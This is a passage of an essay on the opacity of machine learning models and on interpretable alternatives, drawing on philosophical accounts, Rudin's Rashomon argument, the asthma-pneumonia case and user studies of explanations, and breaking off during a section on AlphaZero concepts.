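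Beisbart's own solution is to define opacity as a disposition to resist human knowledge and understanding. It comes in degrees, judged relative to a person or scientist of average ability. We can then call a forest more opaque than a scorecard without saying for whom, and distinguish a model that is hard to understand from one that Ana hasn't looked at yet. Beisbart says it doesn't matter exactly where the average lies, because simulations are opaque on any reasonable choice, but it does matter for loan models. A tree with 40 leaves might be easy for a credit officer to follow but too hard for many applicants, and an average over both groups would describe neither.

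### Models that nobody can explain

The other objection is that it may seem pedantic to call a deeply opaque model a black box only "to" people, since it is one to everyone. Müller calls opacity "shallow" when a bank could find out the reasons for a decision but only tells the customer that "the system has decided". In the "standard" black-box case, the experts don't know the reasons either, and in the "deep" case they could not possibly know them.

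Greif argues that opacity depends on the person in two ways. Individuals differ in what they know and what they want to find out, and all humans have limits on the amount, kind and complexity of information they can take in. A model that exceeds those limits is opaque to everyone, which Humphreys calls essential opacity. On this view, essential opacity is real but still relative to people's abilities, in this case those of all humans, and it deserves its own name because teaching won't remove it.

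Alvarado (2021) disagrees in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, arguing that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from anyone's limitations and would remain if those limitations were removed. Lost records are a plausible example. If the bank overwrote the May version of its forest without keeping a copy, even an investigator with unlimited intelligence might be unable to say why a score changed in June. Alvarado therefore seems right that the cause of opacity can lie entirely outside the person. But the opacity is still somebody's lack of knowledge, and a colleague who had saved the May version would not share it.

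A model can also be opaque because it lacks a good description. *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart, 2026) finds that opacity in Humphreys's sense accounts for only part of what scientists complain about, and that another part comes from the current lack of informative higher-level descriptions of models. If that is correct, a model that nobody can explain today could become explainable once somebody finds a good way to describe it, without any change in the model or in human abilities.

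Demichelis is much more pessimistic about neural networks. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that people learn a word's meaning from its use in particular situations and that no further rule tells them how to apply the rules of language. Developers could not write down rules for recognizing a cat, so they turned to neural networks and showed the computer examples. Demichelis concludes that looking for the rule by which a network calls one picture a cat and another a dog is a mistake, and that people can only interpret what the network does, with some ambiguity left over.

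This is a good reason not to expect a neat definition of "cat" inside a network, but it doesn't show that a system-level explanation is impossible. Unlike a community of speakers, a trained network does follow an exact rule, the arithmetic its weights specify, but that rule is too long for anyone to grasp. The argument also seems to rule out understanding the scorecard, because the bank's staff have no final rule for applying the words "missed payment" either, yet they understand the scorecard perfectly well. Demichelis reserves "explainability" for a mathematical absence of ambiguity, a much higher standard than being able to say roughly how a model will score the next applicant. He agrees that an explainable model may still not be explainable to a particular community.

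### Relying on experts who understand

If the bank's specialists can explain a model and Ana can't, the model is transparent to them and opaque to her. Knowing that they understand it doesn't make her understand it, but it may give her a good reason to rely on the model. Mann and colleagues list deferring to experts among the ways a layperson can deal with opacity, provided there are trustworthy institutions to defer to.

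*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes this as trust by proxy. It requires both a trustworthy model and a trustworthy way of evaluating it. Facts about the model can't settle whether a given expert is trustworthy, because that is a question of trust between people. Ana would want to know whether the expert works for the bank, whether they examined the version now in use, and whether they would have reported any problem they found.

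*The Sanction of Authority* (2021) holds that explanations of a system's inner workings have no direct role in winning public trust. It suggests that offering them to the public would erode trust by implying that people must check the system for themselves. But it also holds that a system should have no part in a decision if nobody can explain to the relevant experts how the system reaches it. It defends the public's right to scrutinize systems and to sue, though someone who knows nothing about a decision may not realize there is anything to sue over. Zednik is more careful. He accepts that some facts may reach a court only through an expert witness, but thinks it important for laypeople to know why their loan applications fail.

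Even a willing expert may be unable to pass on their understanding. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge and concludes that it can fail even when the explainer knows everything, communicates perfectly and wants the same thing as the listener. More knowledgeable explainers may even find it harder, presumably because they have more to search through. The paper concludes that some trust may always be necessary, which seems likely for the forest but much less likely for a five-line scorecard.

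Trust by proxy also depends on what the experts can explain. Humphreys notes that groups in large scientific projects divide the work so that no one person understands all of it, but he thinks the opacity of computation has very different sources. A physicist who trusts a colleague's part of an experiment can usually assume that the colleague understands it. Ana can rely on the bank's specialists in the same way when the model is a scorecard. When it is a neural network, the specialists have no system-level explanation either. They can tell her how they trained it and how often it was right about past borrowers, so relying on them means relying on the network's track record.

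## When a model is too complex to explain as a whole

The bank's specialists have no system-level explanation of its neural network because the network is too complex, but "too complex" can mean several things. A model may have more elements than anyone can keep in mind. Its elements may interact, so people can't understand them one at a time. Its internal features may not match any human concept, and it may have no description much shorter than its computation. These causes often occur together, but a model can have one without the rest.

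### Too many elements

Rudin recommends sparse models, which have few terms, partly because of an old estimate from psychology that people can handle at most five to nine things at once. Ana's scorecard has five items, while the bank's forest has 99,500 questions. An employee who spent ten seconds on each question could read them all in about 35 working days but would have forgotten most of them by the end.

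A long model can still be easy to explain. A scorecard with 200 items worth one point each would be tedious to fill in, but anyone could explain that the score is the number of items that apply. Longer models do create more chances for mistakes, though. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of their entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys, which have 130 or more factors, will contain an error. If the errors are independent, the share is about 73%, compared with 5% for a five-item card.

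### Interactions

On the scorecard, high debts add one point regardless of the applicant's other features. In a forest or a neural network, their effect can depend on those features. High debts might raise the risk by 4 percentage points for someone with a long job history and by 20 for someone who started work last month. Any explanation of how high debts affect the risk would then have to take job history into account.

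The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of features. A model with 50 features has 1,225 pairs that could interact, 19,600 groups of three and 230,300 groups of four. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A trained model won't use all of these combinations, but anyone explaining it has to find out which ones it does use.

Interactions are also harder to understand than a long list. A person can read a list one item at a time, but *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* notes that people can interpret an interaction among several variables correctly only by considering all of them together. *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* describes an experiment in which adults looked for interactions in bar graphs of made-up data. It reports that they could effectively recognize at most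 about four, apparently meaning four variables interacting at once. Each unit in the first layer of the bank's network combines 60 variables.

### Features that match no concept

Even a tiny model can be hard to read. Narwaria (2023), in *Explainable Machine Learning*, trained a neural network with two hidden units to average two numbers, using 1,000 examples. The trained network computes its output y from the inputs a and b like this, where max(0, …) replaces any negative value with zero:

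y = max(0, 0.8283 × max(0, 0.6994a + 0.7760b) − 0.1796 × max(0, 0.4329a + 0.8067b))

For 4 and 10, the result is about 6.99, very close to the true average of 7. But none of the six weights looks like one half. Narwaria sees this missing link between the weights and what the network does as the essence of the black-box problem. An engineer who uses averaging to smooth a signal can smooth it more by averaging three values instead of two, but there is no comparable rule for adjusting the six weights.

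This network is less opaque than Narwaria suggests. If both inputs are positive, multiplying out the brackets gives y = 0.502a + 0.498b, which is almost exactly the average. The formula also shows that the network returns zero whenever the average is negative, so it would fail on two temperatures below zero. The same algebra is much less useful for the bank's network, because its 400 hidden units switch on and off in different combinations for different applicants, and each combination gives a different formula.

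In larger networks, the quantities that the units compute may have no name. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) makes this point about embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent its inputs, which may measure something that has no clear meaning for scientists in the field. Humphreys later called this kind of problem "representational opacity". Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, add that people may learn exactly which features of the world a network tracks and still find them "inscrutable or gerrymandered". A unit in the loan network might respond to applicants whose savings in months exceed their credit history in years, unless they rent. A credit officer could memorize that definition without seeing why it should matter.

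### No shorter description

A good explanation is usually much shorter than the thing it explains, but some computations have no shorter description. Suppose the tree with 1,048,576 end points gives a yes or no at each one, and the answers follow no pattern. A complete description then has to list every answer. Most possible lists of answers can't be shortened much, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long lists. Fewer than one list in 500 has a description at least ten binary digits shorter than the list itself.

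Unlike a random list, a trained tree reflects patterns in borrowers' behavior, and a short description might capture most of them. But a large tree also reflects coincidences in its training data. One of its end points might be based on three past borrowers, two of whom happened to default, and no general rule would predict that.

Humphreys describes something similar in agent-based simulations, where programmers give many simulated individuals simple rules and let them interact. The group can develop patterns that scientists could not have found without running the simulation and may need new terms to describe. He also quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagines a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. Weinberg asks how anyone would recognize temperature or turbulence in the mountain of tape it would produce.

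Water can be described briefly by its temperature and pressure, but that description is hard to find by studying its molecules. Similarly, a neural network may have a short description that no one has found yet. Wetzel and colleagues note that large networks often learn simple representations.

### What "impossible" means in essential opacity

Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of the process's relevant elements. Whether a process meets this definition depends heavily on what "impossible" means.

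Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, observe that philosophers usually count something as possible if it involves no contradiction. Essential opacity would hardly ever occur on that reading, because someone could check every step of a long computation without contradiction. They propose judging possibility by what people can do with finite time, space and mental capacity. Humphreys also cares about what people can do in practice. He dismisses the idea of a future computer that calculates everything instantly as a "philosophical fantasy", and says a weather simulation that took a million years to run would be useless for forecasting.

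Durán and Formanek also distinguish having access to the steps from being able to survey them, which means checking them all in finite time. A computer may produce and discard steps too fast for anyone to record them. Even with a full record, a person may not live long enough to check it. By this standard, the bank's network isn't essentially opaque, because an employee could verify Ana's score in 18 working days. At ten seconds per parameter, checking a language model with 100 billion parameters would take more than 30,000 years. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) observes that neither end users nor engineers can follow the steps behind a language model's output in real time.

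A model can lack a system-level explanation without being essentially opaque in this sense, because checking one score doesn't explain the whole network. An essentially opaque model may also have a system-level explanation, since someone could find a short, accurate description of a computation that is too long to check. Humphreys grants that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists now have to simulate. Zednik expects better analytic tools to make fewer things impossible, because they let people do more with limited time, money and computing power. Essential opacity may therefore not be permanent.

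Durán and Formanek also discuss an objection from Julian Newman, who blames opacity on poor software engineering and holds that well-designed programs, built from separate modules, aren't opaque. They reply that good engineering hides details on purpose, so that a programmer needn't know what the chip is doing. Newman's remedy has a more basic problem with trained models, because programmers can divide their own code into sensible modules, but the training procedure sets a network's weights and isn't designed to make them understandable to people.

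### Where expertise moves the limit

San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* treats opacity as a matter of degree and holds that learning can reduce it only to a minimum that depends on each person's capacities. Ana can eliminate the scorecard's opacity with half an hour of mathematics, but she would need far more training to understand how the bank grew its forest.

Experts also fit more information into the same limited working memory. *Planning Following Stroke* explains this as "conceptual chunking". Velocity is distance divided by time, which relates three quantities, but a speedometer shows it as a single number. A credit officer might similarly combine debts, income and rent into one idea, that the applicant is overstretched. The officer can then think about how this interacts with job history, while Ana, who considers each feature separately, already has four features to keep in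 mind.

Chunking loses detail. The speedometer doesn't show how the speed would change if the same trip took longer, and the idea of being overstretched would hide that a model treats rent differently from other debts. Machine-learning experts have another advantage, because they can write a few lines of code to count how often the forest tests each feature.

None of this helps much once a model is large enough. Even an officer who could keep 70 questions in mind, ten times as many as most people, would be holding less than a thousandth of the forest's questions. No profession has a ready-made concept for a gerrymandered feature, and the officer can't shorten a list without a pattern any more than Ana can. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) calls opacity "perspectival" when it arises only for some users. The scorecard's opacity is perspectival, but most of the opacity of the forest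 and the network arises for all users.

### Not knowing how a model learned

A developer may not understand what a trained network does or how training produced that behavior. Stein and Raidl (2026) separate these two gaps in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. Prediction opacity is not knowing which real-world patterns a trained model uses. Learning opacity is not understanding how the weights changed during training and why training went quickly or slowly, well or badly.

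Most networks learn by repeating one small adjustment to every weight:

new weight = old weight − ε × slope

The slope is how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly, and ε is a small number that the developers choose. The formula is simple, but the slope for each weight can depend on all the other weights, so every adjustment changes the slopes that determine the next adjustments. Stein and Raidl identify this feedback as one source of learning opacity.

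Another source is the starting weights, which developers usually draw at random. Stein and Raidl compare this with systems in which small differences grow, such as repeatedly replacing x with 4x(1 − x), a formula from population biology. After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 leads to about 0.53, while 0.52 leads to about 0.996. The evidence for networks concerns the probability distribution that the starting weights come from rather than their exact values. In one experiment, a network learned successfully with one distribution and failed with another that differed in a single parameter. In another, the choice of distribution changed the error on test data by up to 12%. Stein and Raidl concede that people may disagree about whether such changes are small.

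The result of training also depends on the data and their order. A network trained to classify simple shapes before more varied ones performed differently from one trained on the varied shapes throughout. In another case, researchers made an imperceptible change to one training image, which flipped the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

Weather forecasters face similar sensitivity, but they also never know the exact state of the atmosphere. Developers can have the complete code, data and settings and still be unable to predict even roughly how training will turn out without running it, so more access wouldn't help them. Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible and that reducing it "might be a pipe dream" unless algorithms are built to be interpretable from the outset.

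That conclusion goes further than their argument supports, because people can understand a model without understanding how it was found. Rudin describes an algorithm called CORELS that builds short lists of if-then rules. Trying every possible list on a laptop might take until the end of the universe, so CORELS uses mathematical theorems to rule out most of them and can finish in under a minute. Few judges could follow that search, but any of them could read the three rules it produced for predicting re-arrest. By contrast, the developers of the bank's forest understand its training but not the result. Learning opacity matters a lot to a developer planning the next training run, but Ana and her loan officer mainly need to know what the finished model does.

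### Rashomon sets

The bank may not need a complicated model in the first place. Rudin, who also distrusts explanations added after training, argues that for many high-stakes decisions a simple model would be just as accurate. Her theoretical reason is the Rashomon effect, which the statistician Leo Breiman named after the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Very different models can fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given kind whose error is within a chosen margin of the best one's:

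error of the model ≤ lowest error + margin

Suppose the bank tests its forest and a small tree on 10,000 past loans. Their predictions differ on 800, of which the forest predicts 415 correctly and the tree 385, a gap of 30. If the two models were equally accurate, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 28, so the test is only weak evidence that the forest is better.

Rudin reasons that when data are limited, many models often perform about equally well. The larger and more varied this set of good models, the more likely it is that a simple model can closely approximate at least one of them, in which case the simple model is probably in the set too. To support the claim that many good models exist, she notes that random forests, neural networks and other methods often perform similarly on the same data, although they work quite differently.

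This argument is about what is likely, since a large set of complicated models could in principle contain no simple one. In Scallan's interview with Rudin, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin says that she and her collaborators have since proved, under very general conditions, that simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy. Her examples are loans, criminal risk and many health-care problems. The idea makes sense for lending because two applicants with identical forms can have different luck, so a more detailed model may only be recording the luck of past borrowers.

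A simple model from the Rashomon set would replace the forest without explaining it. Rudin notes that a feature can be important in one good model and unimportant in another. If the bank found an equally accurate scorecard, it could tell Ana how the scorecard judged her, but not how the forest had.

### Recidivism, credit and the New York power grid

Rudin's best-known example compares COMPAS with the three rules from CORELS. The rules predict whether someone will be arrested within two years:

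1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict arrest.

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that the rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and false predictions on data from Broward County, Florida. Anyone can also see what is objectionable about the rules. For example, they predict arrest for every 18-year-old man in the data, even if he has no prior offenses.

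The comparison shows that a court could do without COMPAS, a secret tool that uses 130 factors. It is weaker evidence about complicated machine learning, because secrecy, not machine learning, makes COMPAS a black box. More relevant evidence comes from earlier studies in which standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predicted re-arrest about equally well, across several definitions of re-arrest and many types of crime.

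The credit example is closer to Ana's case. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin reports no difference in performance between interpretable models and black boxes on FICO's data. She and her colleagues entered an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin is describing her own success, but the organizers had expected black boxes to be necessary.

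Rudin came to this view while predicting failures in New York City's power grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1%. She told Scallan that her first black-box attempt was a disaster and that its repair suggestions made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the power engineers could read them and point out mistakes in the models and the data, and the simple models became more accurate than the black boxes had been. If that is typical, tests on fixed data underestimate interpretable models, because they leave out the corrections that readers would make.

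### Newer tests on tables of data

The largest recent test, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, with more than 700,000 training runs. It compared these methods only with one another, so its results can't show whether a forest or a neural network would have done better. On that question, Billa and colleagues cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which focused on additive models and found "strong evidence against the presumed trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability, but they note that it used a narrow selection of datasets.

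Their own results show that the choice of interpretable model can matter a lot. In tasks that predict a quantity, such as a price, the best methods overall were the explainable boosting machine, a modern additive model that learns a curve for each feature, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. Ordinary linear models did worst. A bank that tried only a linear model, and found a forest more accurate, might wrongly conclude that it needed a black box.

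In yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting default, most methods had overlapping results and no stable ranking. Explainable boosting machines did slightly better, and a simple method called naive Bayes did poorly on most datasets. Methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax". The extra training time would probably cost a bank little compared with its lending mistakes.

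In this study, "interpretable" covers a wide range of models. The researchers limited decision trees to a depth of 6, so a tree could have at most 63 questions, which a patient credit officer might learn. An additive model for Ana's bank would have 60 curves, though each could be read separately. The study also counts the nearest-neighbors method as interpretable, which bases each decision on the most similar past cases. The method is easy to describe in a sentence, but predicting its results for new applicants would require knowing the whole archive of past loans.

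The bank can't tell from general tests like these whether its own forest justifies the loss of transparency. Rudin proposes requiring organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For certain high-stakes decisions, she also suggests a stricter rule that would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Even the milder rule would require the bank to test a scorecard before claiming that it needs a 500-tree forest.

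### Images and language

Rudin's claim is strongest for data whose features are meaningful in themselves, such as income or age. A single pixel in an image means little by itself, so a rule about the brightness of pixel 4,017 would be useless, however short. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks brought major gains in accuracy for images, and that interpretability is harder to define for them.

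Rudin proposes building networks that explain their image classifications as people do, by pointing to parts of the picture. Chen, Li and colleagues add a "prototype layer" to the end of an image network. During training, this layer picks out parts of training images that are typical of a class, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. The network then compares parts of a new picture with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a class. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the networks they are based on, though harder to train.

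The network uses the prototypes in its computation, so they are not just an explanation added afterward. But it also learns its own measure of similarity, using the many layers that come before the prototypes. The prototypes fall short of a system-level explanation because a birdwatcher can see that the network matched one head with another, but not whether it matched the color, the shape or the blurred leaves behind them.

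The Rashomon argument is weakest for language models, where it gives much less reason to expect that a simple model could perform as well. In lending, extra detail often adds little because similar applicants have different luck. In a sentence, a small word such as "not" can change what should come next, and developers have enormous amounts of text for training models on such details. Even a crude model that records only how often each word follows another would need 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and it would write mostly nonsense.

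Attempts to make language models interpretable by design have had limited success so far. In 2025 work on sparse circuits, OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each unit had only a few connections. The researchers could trace some simple skills, such as closing a quotation in Python code with the same kind of mark that opened it, to a handful of parts. But much of the models' computation remained unexplained, and they were far smaller than commercial models.

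## What domain experts can understand, and how explanations mislead them

A lung specialist can't tell from a neural network's weights whether asthma raises or lowers the network's estimate of a patient's risk. Once someone describes the relation in words or plots it on a graph, the specialist can judge whether it makes medical sense, which the engineer who built the network often can't. Domain experts therefore depend on explanations of the model, which may be wrong.

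### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to the hospital and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

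The researchers also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana notes that nobody needs a medical background to question this. The project's doctors told the researchers that the pattern was probably real. Because doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

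A credit officer might spot something similar at Ana's bank. If the bank had lent to people with missed payments only when a relative guaranteed the loan, its records might make missed payments appear to lower the risk of default.

An accuracy test would not have exposed the asthma problem. Suppose 11% of other pneumonia patients die, while 20% of asthmatics would die if they stayed at home but only 5% would die in intensive care. If every asthmatic in the hospital's records went to intensive care, a model that gives asthmatics a 5% risk will match the test results, because the test patients received the same treatment as the training patients. A model that gives them a 20% risk will do worse on the test, even though it is a better guide to which patients need a hospital bed.

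The project's researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks. They knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from a network, such as leaving asthma out of the data, but they worried that they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, and the networks would recommend sending them home too. Nobody confirmed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern; the researchers inferred it from the rule-based system. Logistic regression had learned it as well, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

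The doctors helped mainly by explaining the rule, rather than by noticing it. If asthma drugs had protected people against pneumonia, the rule would have been worth keeping. The right response also depends on how people will use the model. In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says the uncorrected model is good for health insurers, presumably because insurers want to predict deaths under the care that patients actually get.

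### What doctors can read from a graph

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained an additive model on it. The model has one graph for each feature, plus ten graphs for pairs of features that interact. Each graph gives the patient a number of points, and an S-shaped curve like the one behind Ana's scorecard turns the total into a risk. A fever above 41.5 °C adds a point or more, which raises a 10% risk to at least 23%. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than a random forest's 0.846.

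The asthma pattern appeared again, and this time a doctor could remove it by setting one graph to zero or redrawing it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s project had missed both patterns even though it had doctors at its meetings and a readable model, which shows that experts can miss things in a model they can read.

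Experts can also find explanations for patterns that aren't real. The graph for age shows a jump in risk at 67, which might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. It shows another at 86, perhaps because doctors treat the very old differently, or perhaps because the model is less reliable at ages with few patients. Above 100 the risk drops, which Caruana and colleagues attribute to mild overfitting, meaning that the model has fitted chance patterns in its training data. They also mention another possible explanation, a rare group of people whose genes help them survive into old age. They present all this as guesswork, and warn that the graphs show correlations and would change if they added or removed features.

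With an additive model, the doctor at least reacts to something the model does. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, so a doctor might find a good medical reason for a pattern that the model doesn't use.

### Doctors, students and heat maps

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested this danger in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* on 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. They used three tasks and taught people the relevant difference in some of them, so that each group was sometimes the one with the expertise:

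| Task | Students | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Male or female monarch butterfly | Learned the difference in the study | Did not know it |
| Monarch or viceroy butterfly | Learned the difference in the study | Learned the difference in the study |
| Pneumonia or collapsed lung on a chest X-ray | Did not know it | Knew it from medical school |

In each task, participants classified four images themselves. For each image, they then saw an explanation of a model's answer and rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The explanation included a heat map, which highlighted either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant one, and a score between 0 and 1 for how faithful the explanation was. The score was based on how often a simple stand-in for the model gave the same or a similar output on slightly altered versions of the image.

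None of the models existed. Han and colleagues drew the heat maps in Adobe Illustrator, chose extreme scores such as 0.05 and 0.95, and told participants that every model was 97% accurate. The table shows how much trust rose, in points on the scale, when one part of the explanation improved and the other stayed the same:

| Participants and task | Relevant heat map instead of irrelevant, high score | Relevant heat map instead of irrelevant, low score | High score instead of low, relevant heat map | High score instead of low, irrelevant heat map |
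|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, X-rays | 0.23 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Students, butterfly sex | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Doctors, butterfly sex | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, while experts base theirs on whether the explanation agrees with what they already know. The evidence about experts is much stronger. Whenever participants knew the subject, a relevant heat map raised their trust by a statistically significant amount. On X-rays, the students' trust hardly responded to either the heat map or the faithfulness score. The only significant effect of faithfulness came from doctors judging butterflies, a subject they knew nothing about. Doctors didn't entirely ignore the score on X-rays. When the heat map was relevant, a high score raised their trust more than the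 students', though this difference narrowly missed significance.

When an explanation had a faithfulness score of 0.05, the doctors' trust was still 1.11 points higher if its heat map highlighted the right part of the lung. An explanation with that score describes almost nothing about the model, so the location of the highlighted area shouldn't matter. One doctor wrote that the heat maps mattered more "than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness scores.

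Laypeople were only partly correct to focus on faithfulness, though Han and colleagues say they were correct, because a faithful explanation can accurately describe a bad model. If it shows that a network bases its diagnosis on the corner of the X-ray, that is a reason to reject the network. Students who couldn't tell which area was relevant had little reason to change their opinion of the model in either direction.

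The finding about experts probably applies beyond medicine, because students who had learned a single fact about butterfly wings behaved much like the doctors. Having something to check the heat map against seems to be enough to produce the effect. The size of the effect is harder to predict in a hospital, where heat maps are often partly right and a mistake can harm a patient. Doctors there may also have no faithfulness score to consult, which would leave them with even less information than in the experiment. Han and colleagues had to devise their score because they knew of no single, easily understood measure.

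The result for laypeople is much less general. Computer science students are probably more comfortable with a numerical score than most patients, so the study provides little evidence about end users.

### Concepts for skin specialists and blackjack players

A heat map marks a region of an image but doesn't show what the network found there. A concept bottleneck model provides that information by first estimating whether the image contains features that specialists have named, such as scale on the skin, and then computing the diagnosis from those estimates alone. A doctor can read the estimates, change one that looks wrong and see whether the diagnosis changes.

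Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested such models in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images as melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts and classified seven of the ten images correctly. All participants could edit the concepts, and half also saw heat maps.

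The experts were right 78.3% of the time. Those with heat maps were right 81.7% of the time, against 75.0% for those without, but the difference wasn't significant. Experts who edited concepts did no better than those who didn't (78.6% against 78.0%). No group of experts saw the diagnosis without the concepts, and none worked without the model, so the study can't show whether the concepts or the model helped.

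Seven of the experts made 93 edits in total. The edits tended to make the concepts more accurate, but only 14 changed the model's diagnosis, and overall they didn't make its diagnoses more accurate. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't use the concepts the way people do. A list of familiar terms could therefore mislead a dermatologist into assuming that the model reasons from those terms to a diagnosis as a doctor would.

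The experts agreed with the model on 81.8% of the images where they left the concepts alone. They agreed with its original diagnosis on only 65.6% of the images where they edited the concepts, which is closer to the model's true accuracy of 70%. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that editing helped experts avoid trusting the model too much. But the experts chose when to edit, and probably did so when a diagnosis already looked wrong to them. They would then have agreed less on those images even if editing had no effect on their trust.

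The second experiment had 104 blackjack players, mostly university staff and students and none of them professionals. A model looked at the cards and suggested a move, and its concepts were facts such as the total of the player's hand. This experiment did include players who saw no explanation:

| Model | Best move chosen, no explanation | Best move chosen, concepts shown |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 84.6% | 91.0% |
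| Less accurate | 78.1% | 81.4% |

The improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042, one-sided test). Editing the concepts made players agree with the model more often but did not significantly improve their play.

Furby and colleagues suggest that experts used the model as a second opinion, while laypeople may have followed it when they were unsure. This is plausible, but the two groups also had different tasks and different models. Blackjack players can check a concept by adding up the cards in front of them, whereas a patient usually has no similar way to check a list of skin features.

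### Explained advice for nurse schedulers

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested explanations on 12 ward managers and assistant managers, who draw up shift plans, and four other nurses. A program suggested six changes to a schedule, such as giving a nurse a day off, and participants accepted or declined each one. They did this once with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without.

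The program followed written rules, so it was not a black box. It searched for changes that reduced a penalty for poor staffing and broken regulations. Each explanation named the part of the penalty that fell most, so it was faithful but very brief.

The explanations had almost no effect on what people decided. Participants accepted an average of 4.50 out of six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without. Their average confidence was 5.75 out of 7 with explanations and 5.69 without, and questionnaires showed no significant difference in trust. A study of 16 people could miss a modest effect, but these averages are nearly identical. Eleven participants still said in interviews that the explanations were meaningful and useful, so asking experts whether they like an explanation is a poor way to learn whether it changes their decisions.

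Eye-tracking glasses showed that, with explanations, the median share of viewing time participants spent on the schedule fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, while the share they spent on the advice rose. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the explanations reassured people and partly replaced their own checks of the schedule. A simpler possibility is that longer advice takes longer to read. The study counted how many suggestions people accepted but not how many of those were good, so it can't show that their decisions got worse.

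In another part of the study, the program forecast staffing needs and drew a shaded band around each forecast to show how uncertain it was. Participants were very good at finding the days that needed action. But when asked which days were the most or least uncertain, many picked the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its widest or narrowest part, despite knowing their wards well and having an on-screen note that explained how to read the band. The band also lowered participants' average confidence from 5.00 to 3.94.

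### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Experts who judge a model by what they already know may reject an idea that is new and correct. Chess is a good place to look for such ideas because programs have long played better than any human. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still recover many human chess concepts from the activity inside its network.

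Not everything in such networks matches human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in its deeper layers.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero's late layers and tried to teach them to people, as they describe in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one. Its network represents every position along the way as a long list of numbers, z. For each concept, the researchers looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfies this condition at each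 step:

v · z(preferred continuation) ≥ v · z(worse continuation)

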